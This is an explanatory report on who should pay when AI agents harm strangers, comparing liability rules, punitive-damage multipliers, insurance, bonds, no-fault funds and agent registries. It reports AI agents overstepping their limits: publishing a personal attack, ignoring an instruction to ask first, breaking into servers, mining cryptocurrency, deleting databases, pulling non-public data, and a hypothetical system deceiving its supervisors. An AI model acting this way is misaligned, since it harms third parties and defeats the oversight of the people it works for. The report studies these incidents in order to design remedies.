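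In February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, but had not authorized the attack or reviewed the post. Under the paper's analysis, the operator's share of the loss depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might bear most of the loss if nothing in the system required a review before publication.

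This approach deals well with a difficult user, but an injured third party would have to prove a complicated case from a log that somebody else holds. The paper proposes that courts presume the worst when a company that controlled the logging kept poor records. Its contractor analogy, like any control test, can also reward users for not supervising the agent, although users who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority could still have to share the loss.

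Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) assigns liability by the kind of agent rather than the details of the incident. It draws on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat from liability while the car drives itself. Interface sorts agents into five levels, and at levels 1 and 2, where an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, the user remains largely liable. Responsibility moves towards developers at levels 3 and 4, and they bear most of it at level 5, where an agent works on open-ended tasks with little human involvement. Interface thinks strict liability may be justified at level 5, and perhaps at level 4 if the built-in checks are weak.

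A developer could reduce its liability by adding approval steps that keep an agent at a lower level of autonomy, which is a useful incentive if the steps work. Alice's agent had such a step and ignored it. Classifying it by its advertised controls would leave her responsible for an agent she could not control. Interface acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for autonomy and that no authority approves agents, whereas Britain approves self-driving cars before they go on the road. Interface would keep users partly liable even at level 5, because they could otherwise deploy dangerous agents without considering the risk.

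In *Liability for Robots*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) describe a rule they call manufacturer residual liability, under which a careless operator pays for the harm and a careless victim bears their own loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if it was careful too.

Suppose each job an agent does has a 10% chance of costing a stranger $100. If the user spends $2 checking the plan, the risk falls to 4%. The developer can then halve it to 2% with research that costs $1 per job. If only careless users are liable, users check the plan, but strangers bear the remaining $4 per job and the developer has no legal reason to do the research. If the developer always pays, users do not check. Under residual liability, users check to avoid paying $10 on average, and the developer spends $1 on research to save $2 in damages. The developer adds $3 to the price of each job, so users pay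 $5 in all, which is the job's full cost to society, and they request only jobs worth at least that much to them.

The last step works only if the developer charges by the job. A user with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for another run and may still run the agent too often. Proving that a user was careless could also become as expensive as proving that a developer was careless, though the companies could dispute who was careless after one of them had paid the victim.

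| | *Acting with AI* | Interface | Guerra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent ignores her instruction to ask first | Developer or seller, for lack of an effective check | Mainly the developer, if she had little real control | Developer |
| A user keeps running an agent after seeing it break into a server | User shares the loss | User shares the loss | User |
| An agent mines cryptocurrency during an unrelated task | Developer | Developer, at the higher levels | Developer, if the user was careful |

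The three schemes give the same result in most cases. They differ most when the user and the developer both took every reasonable precaution and the agent still did something harmful to finish its task. Only residual liability reliably gives the injured third party someone to claim damages from, so it is the best of the three for pricing external harm.

Stricter liability is harder to apply to open models, because their developers may neither charge for them nor know who uses them. The law could treat the company that turns an open model into an agent and sells it as the manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act, a bill summarized by the Senate Judiciary Committee, takes a similar approach. It would apply product liability to developers, and also to deployers that substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it. If a user builds an agent from an open model at home, anyone it harms may be able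 to sue only the user.

### Multiplying the damages

None of this helps a stranger who never finds out whom to sue. A court cannot charge defendants it never sees, but it can charge more to those it does. In the running example, the faster route earns the user $60 and costs a stranger $100. The stranger traces the user half the time and then wins 40% of the time, so one claim in five succeeds. For the user to expect a cost of $100, one-fifth of the damages must equal $100, and the damages must therefore be $500. In general:

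Damages = harm ÷ chance that a claim succeeds

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell defended this formula in 1998 as the proper basis for punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what compensates the victim. The court has to start from the whole harm. If it counts only $70 of the stranger's $100 loss and multiplies that by five, the user expects to pay $70. That would deter a user who stands to gain $60, but one who stands to gain $80 would still go ahead.

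The formula fails when the defendant cannot pay the damages. A user with $250 and a one-in-five chance of losing it all faces an expected cost of $50, so the user still takes the faster route, which is worth $60. Raising the damages to $5,000 or $5 million would not deter this user, because the threat works only on someone with more than $300 to lose.

Courts could also choose the wrong multiplier. The user in the earlier example who acted openly had an 81% chance of having to pay. If damages were $500, her expected cost would be $405 for $100 of harm, which would deter many worthwhile acts. A court should therefore consider how hard each defendant was to catch, and charge more to those who hid. Larger awards also attract more lawsuits. If the prospect of $500 raised the chance of having to pay from one in five to two in five, the expected cost would be $200, twice the harm. Paying part of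 each award to the state would reduce this effect.

In the United States, the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a jury found that a car buyer had lost $4,000 because BMW had not told him that his new car had been repainted. The Supreme Court struck down $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times his loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards would be valid if the punitive part was ten or more times the compensation. The $500 award would easily meet that test, since $400 of it is punitive and $100 is compensation. If only one claim in 50 succeeded, the formula would give $5,000, and the ratio of 49 to 1 would probably be too high. But *Gore* allows higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect, which could help the victims of an anonymous agent.

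*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle, because the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. If an agent costs 100 strangers $100 each and only one of them sues, multiplying that person's award by 100 would come close to punishing the defendant for harming the other 99. Most states also require malice, recklessness or something similar for punitive damages, so users who were merely careless would not owe them. Legislatures can avoid some of these problems by writing a multiplier into a statute, as American antitrust law does by tripling a victim's damages.

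### Charging for disasters before they happen

Some harms are so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. A developer worth $50 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. Unable to recruit enough people honestly, it hides the problem from its supervisors and manipulates people into taking part. A court could award those people compensation for their injuries. But a system that deceives and manipulates people might have done something far worse in another setting, so Weil would add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe.

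Suppose the developer's system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer has only $50 billion to lose, so its expected payment is just $500,000. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If the court adds $95 million in punitive damages whenever that accident happens, the developer's expected payment rises by $9.5 million, to the full $10 million. The developer can afford those damages, and it has a reason to make the system safer before any disaster occurs.

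The proposal depends on an estimate of the chance of disaster, which nobody can make with confidence. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the developer should pay only a tenth as much. A developer may also learn to prevent the small accidents that reveal the risk of a large one without reducing that risk. The proposal also needs a victim with a loss to claim, and some of the most worrying incidents have caused almost no loss. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, an alert maintainer stopped it, so there was almost nothing to compensate.

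American law would also need to change. Weil accepts that courts would have to award punitive damages even when no person had acted maliciously or recklessly. The Supreme Court has let juries consider harm that a defendant might have caused, but in *Philip Morris* it said that this meant potential harm to the person suing, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. A civil penalty paid to the government might fit the Constitution better.

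In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model a company that chooses how much its product will decide without a person and how much to spend on safety research. The product can cause ordinary losses to third parties and, rarely, harm so extreme that making the company pay in full is impractical. Chen and Hua find that making the company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if the company does less research as a result.

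Suppose that letting an agent act without approval earns its developer an extra $8 per job, but causes an average of $5 in ordinary harm and $6 in extreme harm for which nobody can collect damages. Society is $3 worse off, but a developer that pays only the $5 will still remove the approval step. If the law sets damages for ordinary losses at 170% of the harm, the developer expects to pay $8.50, more than the $8 it would gain, so it keeps the approval step.

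The higher charge does not encourage research aimed at the extreme risk. If $1 of research per job cut the extreme harm from $6 to $1, autonomy would cost society $7 and be worth having. But the developer would still owe $8.50 for ordinary losses, so it would not do the research or remove the approval step. Chen and Hua find that liability can lead to the best outcome when research reduces risk in general, but not when it targets the extreme risk. In a later version, Chen and colleagues add that regulation can work better in that case. These results come from a model of products such as self-driving cars, and no court has the figures needed to set the right percentage for an AI agent.

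### Immunity in exchange for safeguards

Other reformers would reduce liability for companies that take precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a bargain that gives developers immunity in return for measures such as independent audits and public disclosures. Companies may be more open about their agents' failures if the information cannot be used to sue them. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a limited version that would require greater transparency and cover only AI tools used by trained professionals. According to NBC News, it would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

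Immunity would leave victims uncompensated. If an audit reduced a seller's break-ins from five a year to two, outsiders would still lose $140,000. Under negligence, a careful seller would not owe them that money either. Immunity would make victims worse off than they are now if an audit demanded less than reasonable care, or if a company passed its audit and then ignored a danger the auditors had missed. A company that passed would also lose its financial reason to reduce the risk further. Haykel sees promise in combining immunity with other approaches, including funds that compensate victims regardless of fault.

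The damages formula suggests a way to reward companies for prompt reporting without leaving the victim to bear the loss. When a company promptly reports its agent's break-in, a successful claim becomes much more likely, so there is little reason to multiply the damages. The company could owe only the $100, while one that concealed the same break-in would owe $500.

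## Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

If a user owes $500 in damages but has only $250, an insurer that covers the claim can pay the victim in full. But the user no longer bears the loss. Only the premium can still give the user a financial reason to prevent the harm, and how well it does so depends on what the insurer can observe.

### What a premium charges for

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers whose agents could all take the faster route, which earns the user $60 and costs a stranger $100. A hundred customers' agents take it, and every stranger claims in full, so the insurer pays out $10,000. If the insurer can see who took the route, it can charge those customers $100 each and the others nothing. If it can't, it has to charge everyone $10. The table shows what each customer gains or loses, leaving out the insurer's own costs.

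| | Customer takes the faster route | Customer takes the ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer can see who took it | Loses $40 | Breaks even |
| Insurer cannot see who took it | Gains $50 | Loses $10 |

The strangers get their $100 in both cases, but only the first premium gives customers a reason to avoid harming them. Under the flat premium, a customer who switches to the faster route gains $60 and adds only ten cents to each customer's premium. If all 1,000 switch, the premium rises to $100 and each is $40 worse off than if nobody had. Economists call it moral hazard when insured people take less care.

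Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each claim, called the deductible. A $70 deductible would make the faster route unprofitable if every stranger claimed. But if only one claim in five succeeds, as in the earlier example, the customer would pay an average of only $14 per claim.

The flat premium also drives away careful customers, who pay $10 for cover they never use. If half of the 900 careful customers leave, the insurer must charge the remaining 550 customers about $18 each, which gives more of the careful ones a reason to leave. This is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy at a flat price are those who expect to cost the insurer more than they pay.

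Even a fully informed insurer charges only for the claims it expects to pay. If the faster route is worth $60 to the user and a stranger has a one-in-five chance of recovering $70, the insurer would pay $14 on average, and an accurate premium would leave the user $46 ahead. Insurance doesn't address harm to victims who never find the user or losses that courts refuse to compensate.

The same limit applies to how often people run their agents. Under strict liability, an insurer could charge $5 for each run of the purchasing agent described earlier, to cover the harm that remains after reasonable care. Negligence creates no liability for that harm, so the insurer would have no reason to charge for it.

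### When one model fails for everyone

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss in a year, and the losses are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $700,000 and $1.3 million. It can therefore charge each customer a little over $100 and keep a modest reserve. But if all the customers' agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw makes every agent fail that year, the average loss is still $100 per customer, but in the bad year the insurer owes $100 million. Signing up more customers who use the same model only makes that bill larger.

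This is a realistic worry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* adds that one failure could produce claims under several kinds of policy at once, so an insurer cannot protect itself just by selling a mix of policies.

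Developers can reduce the danger by patching flaws quickly, and many companies that build on these models keep a second supplier ready. Trout and colleagues found that shared weaknesses had so far appeared mostly in demonstrations and had not caused a major insured loss. Insurers still keep coverage limits low and exclude failures of the underlying model. Such an exclusion may leave a victim unpaid in the cases where a small deployer is least able to pay.

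### The market in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI agents is unintended. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. This "silent" cover can compensate victims, but the customer's premium doesn't depend on whether it uses agents or how safe they are.

Existing cyber insurance wording fits AI agents awkwardly. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains that a cyber policy generally pays after an event such as a data breach or ransomware, whether or not AI helped cause it. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker.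 A company in Hugging Face's position would want it to count as one, while a company in OpenAI's position would need a different kind of cover, for harm that its own agents do to others.

Some losses clearly involve no attacker. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a coding agent that in April deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. That loss fell first on the agent's user, but a similar accident could destroy a stranger's data.

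Other insurers are excluding the risk. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Trout and colleagues found that several insurers had also filed their own exclusions, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the forms so far. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American among the insurers seeking permission to exclude AI. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without noticing. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they worry about it.

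When an insurer excludes harm caused by AI agents, a wealthy company must pay for that harm itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent it. But the victims of a company that can't afford to pay may get nothing.

Dedicated AI insurance policies are small. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for risks such as false outputs and poor model performance, and the largest standalone policies pay up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think that a single large business could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. Trout and two of these colleagues work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes one of the standards they discuss.

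### Why insurers have so little to go on

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims. In Hinton (2026), *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Allianz reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in its claims data. Confirmed losses are still fairly low, but insurers record many AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, and most have no system for identifying them.

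Public records give insurers little data on the harm AI agents do to third parties. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Faked images and copyright disputes feature heavily, while companies that only deploy AI rarely appear. An insurer could use these records to estimate the cost of a copyright claim, but would learn very little about how often, for example, a purchasing agent overloads a stranger's server.

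Lawsuits are an especially skewed sample of harms. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared a database of AI incidents with the opinions of US federal courts. About 26% of the incidents were failures, limitations or safety problems of the AI system itself. This category best fits a rogue agent, and it had no clear counterpart in the court opinions. An insurer pays nothing for a harm that nobody sues over, so it is correct to leave that harm out of the premium. But if society is trying to charge people for the harm they cause, leaving it out means they still don't pay for it.

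Trout and colleagues add that old data would soon mislead insurers anyway, because the models change every few months. They would rather have insurers test each system before covering it, by measuring how often it fails at ordinary tasks and how badly it behaves under attack. They would also have insurers charge by use, as some motor insurers charge by the mile, with model developers supplying the figures.

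### Pricing an agent from its own records

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go further and set the price from an agent's trace, the record of its actions during a task. They call this method trace-economic underwriting.

Software first sorts the actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each one on how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it came, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The score for the whole task combines the average action with the worst ones. Fixed rules turn this score, together with the customer's type of business and the value of its assets, into a chance of a claim and a likely loss. The insurer's expected payment is then:

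Expected payment = (chance of a claim) × (attribution) × (insurer's share) × (loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit)

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $60,000 loss. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit, so $40,000 of the loss is insured, and the insurer pays 90% of that. If the attribution score is 0.8, the expected payment is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $576. An agent that only reads the customer's documents would cost almost nothing to insure, even if it ran on the same model.

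Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on the traces differed by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then left, as adverse selection theory predicts.

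These figures are less impressive than they look, because the losses and the prices were calculated with the same rules. A harder test used 5,000 real records from coding agents. Given one failed run and one successful run, the trace score ranked the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. Those amounts come from public cases and assumptions rather than insurers' claims.

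Accurate premiums alone did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when a risky trace triggered a check before the agent could act. On 1,000 real coding records, such checks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They required reviewing 19% of the tasks, compared with 51% for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same reduction.

The method would need changes before it could price harm to strangers. It treats reading as harmless because reading can be undone or ignored, which may be true of a customer's own files. But an agent that reads a stranger's medical records has already done harm, and OpenAI's agent did something similar when it retrieved non-public data from the Medicare portal. The method also ties the expected payment to the attribution score, so a fall in the score from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve the payment to $288, although the victim would lose just as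 much. An insurer can reasonably charge less for harm that is hard to prove, but this rewards customers whose agents cause harm that is hard to trace.

The method also works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer cannot collect comparable records for a general-purpose agent, so a firm's invoice-paying agent might qualify but Alice's personal assistant probably would not.

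An insurer with access to traces may also discover a break-in that the victim has not noticed, and it saves money by not reporting it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. A law that let insurers monitor agents would need to require the insurers to report what they found.

Insurance has made some activities much safer. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began studying past claims in the mid-1980s to find out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for cover, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training may explain part of the fall. An injured patient's family also knew which hospital to sue, an advantage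 that insurers would lack with AI agents.

### Five ways to fill the gaps

Reformers have proposed several ways to make sure that money is available for victims. They differ in who supplies it.

| Proposal | Who pays | Shortfall it closes | Shortfall it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability cover | Users, deployers or developers, through premiums | Defendants who cannot pay | Untraced users and losses the law does not compensate |
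| Bonds or staked assets | Whoever sends the agent, in advance | Small harms by users who are poor or anonymous | Losses larger than the deposit |
| Industry pool | All the developers that belong to it | Losses too large for one developer | Everyday losses and developers outside the pool |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, unless developers pay a fee | Losses too large for the whole industry | Developers' weak incentive to prevent disasters |
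| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays the levy | Victims who cannot find a defendant or prove fault | The culprit's gain |

### Compulsory cover

Most countries require drivers to insure against injuring other people, because many drivers could not pay for a serious accident. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend a similar requirement for some uses of AI. This would directly address the judgment-proof problem. The user with $20,000 whose agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss would pay only $2 on average for $100 of expected harm. With $1 million of compulsory cover, the premium would be about $100 plus the insurer's costs. If a cautious legislature required only $50,000 of cover, the premium would be about $5 plus those costs.

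The clearest examples of such laws concern self-driving vehicles. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they could pay a $5 million judgment, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020, the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left that requirement out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022, and has since withdrawn the proposal.

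The British rule is attractive because the victim can be paid before the companies settle whose software failed. But it mainly covers injury and property damage. An equivalent rule for software agents would also have to cover financial loss and leaked data to help Alice's victims.

An insurance requirement would be harder to enforce for AI agents than for cars. A police officer can read a number plate, yet roughly one in seven American drivers is uninsured. Nobody can see whether an agent visiting a website is insured. Requiring developers to insure would mean checking a few dozen companies instead of millions of users, but the largest developers can already pay for most losses. The requirement would matter most for small deployers and people who run open models on their own computers, who are also the hardest to check.

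Compulsory insurance would give insurers power over which agents people may use. If no insurer would cover a general-purpose assistant, the requirement would amount to a ban. A ban may be reasonable for an agent with access to other people's money, but excessive for one that books haircuts. A legislature could start with narrow roles, such as trading or bulk purchasing, where insurers may be able to estimate the risk.

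### Bonds and staked assets

A bond avoids moral hazard because users put up their own money and lose it if their agent causes harm. Even a small bond can work. In the restaurant example, holding two spare tables for a last-minute choice was worth $10 to the user and cost other people $50 on average. A deposit of $6 a table, lost if the user cancels late, would cost the user $12 and make the extra bookings unprofitable. A deposit of $25 a table would charge the user for the full $50 of harm, and someone who valued the choice at more than that could still pay for it.

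The restaurant would not need to know the user's name or go to court, because it would already hold the money. The deposit would also deter a harm for which the disappointed diners have no legal claim, although they would receive none of it. Xu and colleagues mention Hu and Chen's proposal for a decentralized system in which agents operate with money staked behind them. Such a system could extend the idea to agents that deal with many strangers.

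If users must post a deposit, somebody has to decide when they lose it. A software maintainer could ask for $20 with every bug report and return it if the report was honest and competent. But the maintainer would profit from calling a good report bad, and some people who find real flaws would not risk $20 to report them. A neutral arbiter would help but could easily cost more than $20.

Bonds are poorly suited to rare disasters. To guarantee payment of a $1 million loss, a user would have to set aside $1 million. If that money could otherwise earn 5%, the bond would cost $50,000 a year to guard against $100 of expected harm. Insurance is much cheaper because thousands of customers can share the same reserve. Bonds also protect only people who can demand one in advance, which excludes a company whose servers an agent breaks into.

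### Industry pools and government backstops

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers insure one another, through a company they jointly own, against losses too large for ordinary insurers. If a developer with $50 billion caused an $80 billion loss, nine others could cover the missing $30 billion by paying about $3.3 billion each. Sharing this liability would give developers a strong reason to inspect one another's safety work, which they understand better than any outside insurer does.

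Proposals for AI developers to insure one another through a shared pool are modelled on nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a body to inspect plants and a mutual insurer that charged lower premiums for good results. Serious incidents then declined sharply. But the operators created that insurer to cover their own uninsured losses, and a damaged reactor is a disaster for its owner even if nobody outside is hurt. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's systems may do no damage to its developer's property, so a pool of developers would have the same reason to prevent such losses only if the law made developers liable for them.

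A pool of AI developers would also have far fewer members to share the cost. If they used similar training methods, several might suffer the same failure at once. Because they compete fiercely, they might use inspections to learn one another's secrets or to raise the cost of entry for newcomers.

A pool could raise some money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance.

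Only a government can pay for losses beyond what private insurers can cover, a limit that Trout and colleagues put at around $50 billion for an AI disaster. They point to the Price-Anderson Act, under which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an American nuclear accident and the reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, with the government behind them. Without such an arrangement, insurers may suddenly withdraw coverage after a disaster. When they excluded terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines and builders could not meet the insurance conditions in their contracts until the government stepped in.

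The objection to a free government guarantee is that taxpayers are third parties too. Suppose a $100 billion AI disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, for an expected annual cost of $100 million. If insurers and developers covered the first $13.5 billion, their share of that expected cost would be $13.5 million, and the public's would be $86.5 million. Developers would then underinvest in safety by about as much as if they were judgment-proof. The government could charge them an annual fee of $86.5 million, lower for those with better safeguards. Nobody knows the real probability well enough to set the fee with confidence, but even an inaccurate fee is better than a free guarantee. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism scheme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

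Even a government that promises nothing in advance would come under great pressure to help after a catastrophe, so developers can already count on some public help without paying for it. Weil's proposal to add punitive damages after smaller accidents would charge them for part of the risk before a catastrophe happens.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund could help a person who has lost $3,000 and doesn't know whose agent was responsible, which none of these schemes reliably does. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers finance through a levy, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers. An American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose, pays people without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless.

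Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks in a year, and untraced agents cost 1,000 strangers $100 each. A levy of one cent a task would raise the $100,000 needed to compensate those strangers in full. A fund could also handle harms that are too scattered for the courts. The website that lost five cents to each of 2,000 agents could make a single claim for $100 instead of pursuing 2,000 users.

Claimants would still have to show that an AI agent caused the loss. This is easy enough after a car accident, which usually leaves an injured person and often a witness. But a shop whose server crashed for ordinary reasons might blame an agent, either by mistake or dishonestly. The fund's administrators would need a way to tell an agent's break-in from a human hacker's. If they couldn't, it might be fairer to compensate victims of both. They would also have to decide which losses to cover, since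 paying for every hour that volunteers waste on useless bug reports could quickly exhaust the fund.

A flat levy deters even less than the $10 premium, because the user who takes the faster route still gains $60 and pays one cent. The fund could restore some deterrence by suing any culprit it could identify. Suing would be worthwhile more often for a fund with thousands of similar claims than for one stranger who had lost $100.

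The fund could also charge each developer according to the harm its models had caused. If two developers each handled half of the ten million tasks, and the first one's models caused $90,000 of the $100,000 in harm, the first would pay 1.8 cents a task and the second 0.2 cents. A $30,000 safeguard that halved the claims arising from the first developer's models would then save that developer $45,000 a year. To set those rates, the fund would need to know whose model each agent was running, but not which user had sent it.

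## Registering and identifying agents

A victim has to find out which user sent the agent in order to sue that user, but not to claim from a compensation fund. In the running example, perfect tracing alone would raise the user's expected legal cost only from $14 to $28, well below the $60 that the faster route is worth, so deterrence would also require stricter liability or higher damages.

### Why it is hard to say which agent did it

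Unlike a driver, who can be in only one car at a time, an agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a job, and then delete the copies. Arbel and colleagues describe further complications. Copies start out identical but drift apart as they receive different instructions. Agents built on rival companies' models can share a task, so that no single model makes the harmful decision. A long-running agent may get a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains. Investigators can't identify an agent by inspecting its model, because nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its code, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons.

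Some of the confusion may be deliberate. In one example, a user disables a model's safeguards and has it launch fifteen copies of a free model, which lure an innocent person's assistant into a break-in. Even people who mean no harm have some reason to keep their agents hard to trace, since they can't be sure what the agents will do. Making a new copy of an agent costs almost nothing, while a human fraudster has to steal a new identity.

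### Credentials, identifiers and registers

A credential proves that a program is allowed to do something, but doesn't identify the program. An identifier is a label that stays with an agent wherever it acts, like an aircraft's tail number. A legal register links that label to a person who is responsible for the agent.

Common protocols already let agents log in to a service and show that an account holder authorized them. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that these protocols do not establish who is legally responsible for an agent. They report that banks have begun blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because no agreed standard covers who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

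*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for identifiers, would give an ID to each "instance" of a system, roughly one user's chat session. The ID would combine a unique label with information such as the name of the company running the agent, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it. Unlike a login token, which usually works at only one service, the ID would stay with the agent across services. If a faulty agent began flooding several websites with requests, each site could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could then shut it down.

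In another of their examples, a user's agent creates a team of agents to make scam phone calls. The phone company records an ID with each call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

IDs are useful only if they are hard to fake. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a website, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections protect against altered IDs, and digital signatures protect against invented ones. To stop people from misusing genuine IDs, the company running an agent has to bind the ID to that agent's own messages.

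Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for large financial transactions and agents that contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how many requests those agents could make. A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), left open when an ID should reveal the user and whether anyone should keep a registry.

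Hadfield called for a registry of AI agents in October 2024. Hadfield would require agents to register before doing business online, because workers have to show identification and companies have to register a name and address. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration. A named person or business would be responsible for each agent, and the agent would disclose their identity in every transaction. American states impose a similar rule on companies from other states, which must name somebody local whom people can sue. Hadfield admits that it is hard to say what counts as one agent when agents can be copied, but notes that the law often draws artificial boundaries, as when it requires a partnership to dissolve formally. Hadfield also suggests that people may need to be able to sue the agent itself, which would then need its own assets.

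### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin identity*, which lets the law tie an agent's acts to a person, from *thick identity*, which lets it tell AI agents apart as separate actors with fairly stable goals. Thin identity makes it possible to hold people liable. Thick identity is meant for harm that no person could reasonably have prevented, which the law can discourage only by influencing the agent.

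They compare such an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it. But the employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself, so the law also needs a way to punish him.

Punishment works only if it reaches the right actor. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna can take the punishment while Betty carries on, so a court would have to punish both. By the same reasoning, courts would have to know which AI agents share goals, and two copies of one model may not share them.

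Thin identity is enough for most of the 2026 incidents, because each agent had a company behind it that could have contained it better. Alice's case is closer to what Arbel and colleagues have in mind, since she had told her agent to ask first and its suppliers may have taken reasonable care. Even in her case, the law could make the developer pay regardless of fault. That would give the developer a reason to keep improving the agent, and no one would have to establish what the agent wanted.

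### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to establish both kinds of identity through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register names its owners. A managing agent holds the master digital key and issues limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to inspect network settings or to spend up to $100.

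A shop could check an agent's signature against the register in a fraction of a second and confirm that the A-corp exists and that the agent may make the purchase. If the register had shown that the café's agent could order no more than 10,000 paper cups, the supplier's system would have rejected the café's mistaken order for 50,000 before the supplier turned another customer away.

The signature achieves thin identity by leading to the A-corp and its owners. The argument for thick identity takes more steps:

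1. AI agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles and costs.
2. They need resources to reach their goals, especially computing power.
3. A-corps hold those resources, and a court can take them away if an A-corp harms somebody.
4. The managing agent therefore avoids causing harm and shares control only with agents that have the same goals.
5. A-corps that share control unwisely lose their assets and disappear. The survivors behave like single actors that respond to liability.

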